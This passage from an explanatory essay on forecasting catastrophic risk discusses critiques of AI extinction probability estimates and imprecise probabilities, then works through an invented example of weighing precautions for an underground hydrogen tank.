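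A forecaster can also calculate the probability from a theory. This works for asteroids because astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the frequency of large ones. They can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. There is no comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond.

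That leaves personal judgment, on which people differ enormously. In the Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it below 0.12%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' explanations and found the same sort of speculation anyone might offer. They think allowing for mistakes in the model doesn't help, because no model can be used to estimate the chance that it is itself wrong.

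They also suspect that the estimates are too high, both because worried people are more likely to enter the field and because a scoring rule heavily penalizes anyone who gives a very low probability to something that then happens. Under that rule, they say, an unsure forecaster should choose a figure near the top of their range.

The point about scoring is weaker than the others because, as the paper acknowledges, the rule rewards forecasters for reporting the mean of their range. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 2% should report about 1%. That doesn't exaggerate the risk, because the mean is the overall chance of disaster implied by their beliefs.

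Their strongest argument is about legitimacy. A government that restricts people has to give reasons the public can examine, and "an expert feels that the risk is 10%" is not such a reason. They therefore place the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, such as limits on publishing downloadable AI models, and leave aside the possibility that the estimates are too low.

One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their own claim that restrictions are unnecessary and likely to increase it. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. The reply seems fair, because a government that does nothing is also relying on a probability, even if it never writes one down. But the reply doesn't answer the demand for reasons, which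 applies to anyone who uses a number to defend a policy.

Another reader pointed out that to judge a policy, a government has to compare the risk with it and the risk without it, and a single probability of doom doesn't show the difference. For example, if we were certain to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the chance of extinction from asteroids would be close to zero, but we would still have to look for them.

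Forecasters who don't trust a single number can give a range. Philosophers and statisticians have developed this into a theory of imprecise probabilities, in which a forecaster holds the set of probabilities that the evidence allows. One option is better than another if it does better under every probability in the set. When the set is wide, this test often leaves the choice between several options undecided. Some people then choose the option with the best worst case, but this means the most alarming probability in the set determines the choice, however poor the grounds for including it.

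Often a forecaster only needs to find the break-even point, the probability above which a precaution is worth taking. If that point lies well outside the range, people who disagree about the risk can still agree about what to do.

### A worked adjustment

Suppose a company wants to store hydrogen near a town in a new kind of underground tank. The company's safety analysis puts the chance of a major explosion in the first ten years at 1 in 10,000 (all numbers here are invented). A forecaster working for the town confirms that this estimate assumes the model is correct and includes no added margin for error.

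The forecaster then judges how likely the analysis is to be so flawed that its figure is useless. The analysts used a well-tested method, but the design is new and nobody outside the company has checked their work. The forecaster settles on 10% but considers anything from 3% to 30% reasonable.

For the fallback, the forecaster finds two base rates. Existing underground gas stores have had major explosions at a rate of 0.2% per decade. Industrial plants with completely new designs have had comparable accidents in 3% of their first decades. The tank resembles both, so the forecaster takes the average, 1.6%. Putting these numbers into the formula for flawed arguments gives

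0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 1.6% = about 0.17%, or 1 in 600.

The result ranges from 0.016%, when the chance of a flaw and the fallback both take their lowest values, to 0.9%, when both take their highest. Changing one input at a time shows which one affects the result most.

| Input | Lowest and highest values | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|
| Company's estimate | 0.002% to 0.05% | 0.16% to 0.21% |
| Chance of a serious flaw | 3% to 30% | 0.06% to 0.49% |
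| Fallback | 0.2% to 3% | 0.03% to 0.31% |

The fallback matters most, closely followed by the chance of a flaw. The company's own estimate hardly matters, though it probably took the most work.

As a rough check, NASA's method with a margin ratio of 4 would raise the company's 0.01% to 0.05%, which is within the forecaster's range but below the central estimate. The estimates differ because in NASA's method the missing risk is proportional to the calculated risk, while the forecaster's method is based on how often similar plants have exploded.

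Now suppose an explosion would do £4 billion of damage, and the town is considering three precautions, each of which would halve the chance of an explosion.

| Measure | Cost | Worth it if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| Gas alarms | £100,000 | 0.005% |
| Blast wall | £2 million | 0.1% |
| Much deeper tank | £50 million | 2.5% |

The alarms are worth buying at every estimate in the forecaster's range, and even if the company's analysis is exactly right. The deeper tank isn't worth its cost at any estimate in the range, at least if we count only expected damage. The blast wall is worth building at the central estimate of 0.17%, but not at the low end.

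Before paying for the wall, the town should find out how new the design is, since the fallback depends mainly on that. If engineers can show that the tank is mostly made of parts that existing gas stores have used for years, the forecaster might give the gas stores' base rate 80% of the weight instead of half. The fallback would then drop to 0.76% and the overall risk to about 0.085%, and the wall would no longer be worth its cost.
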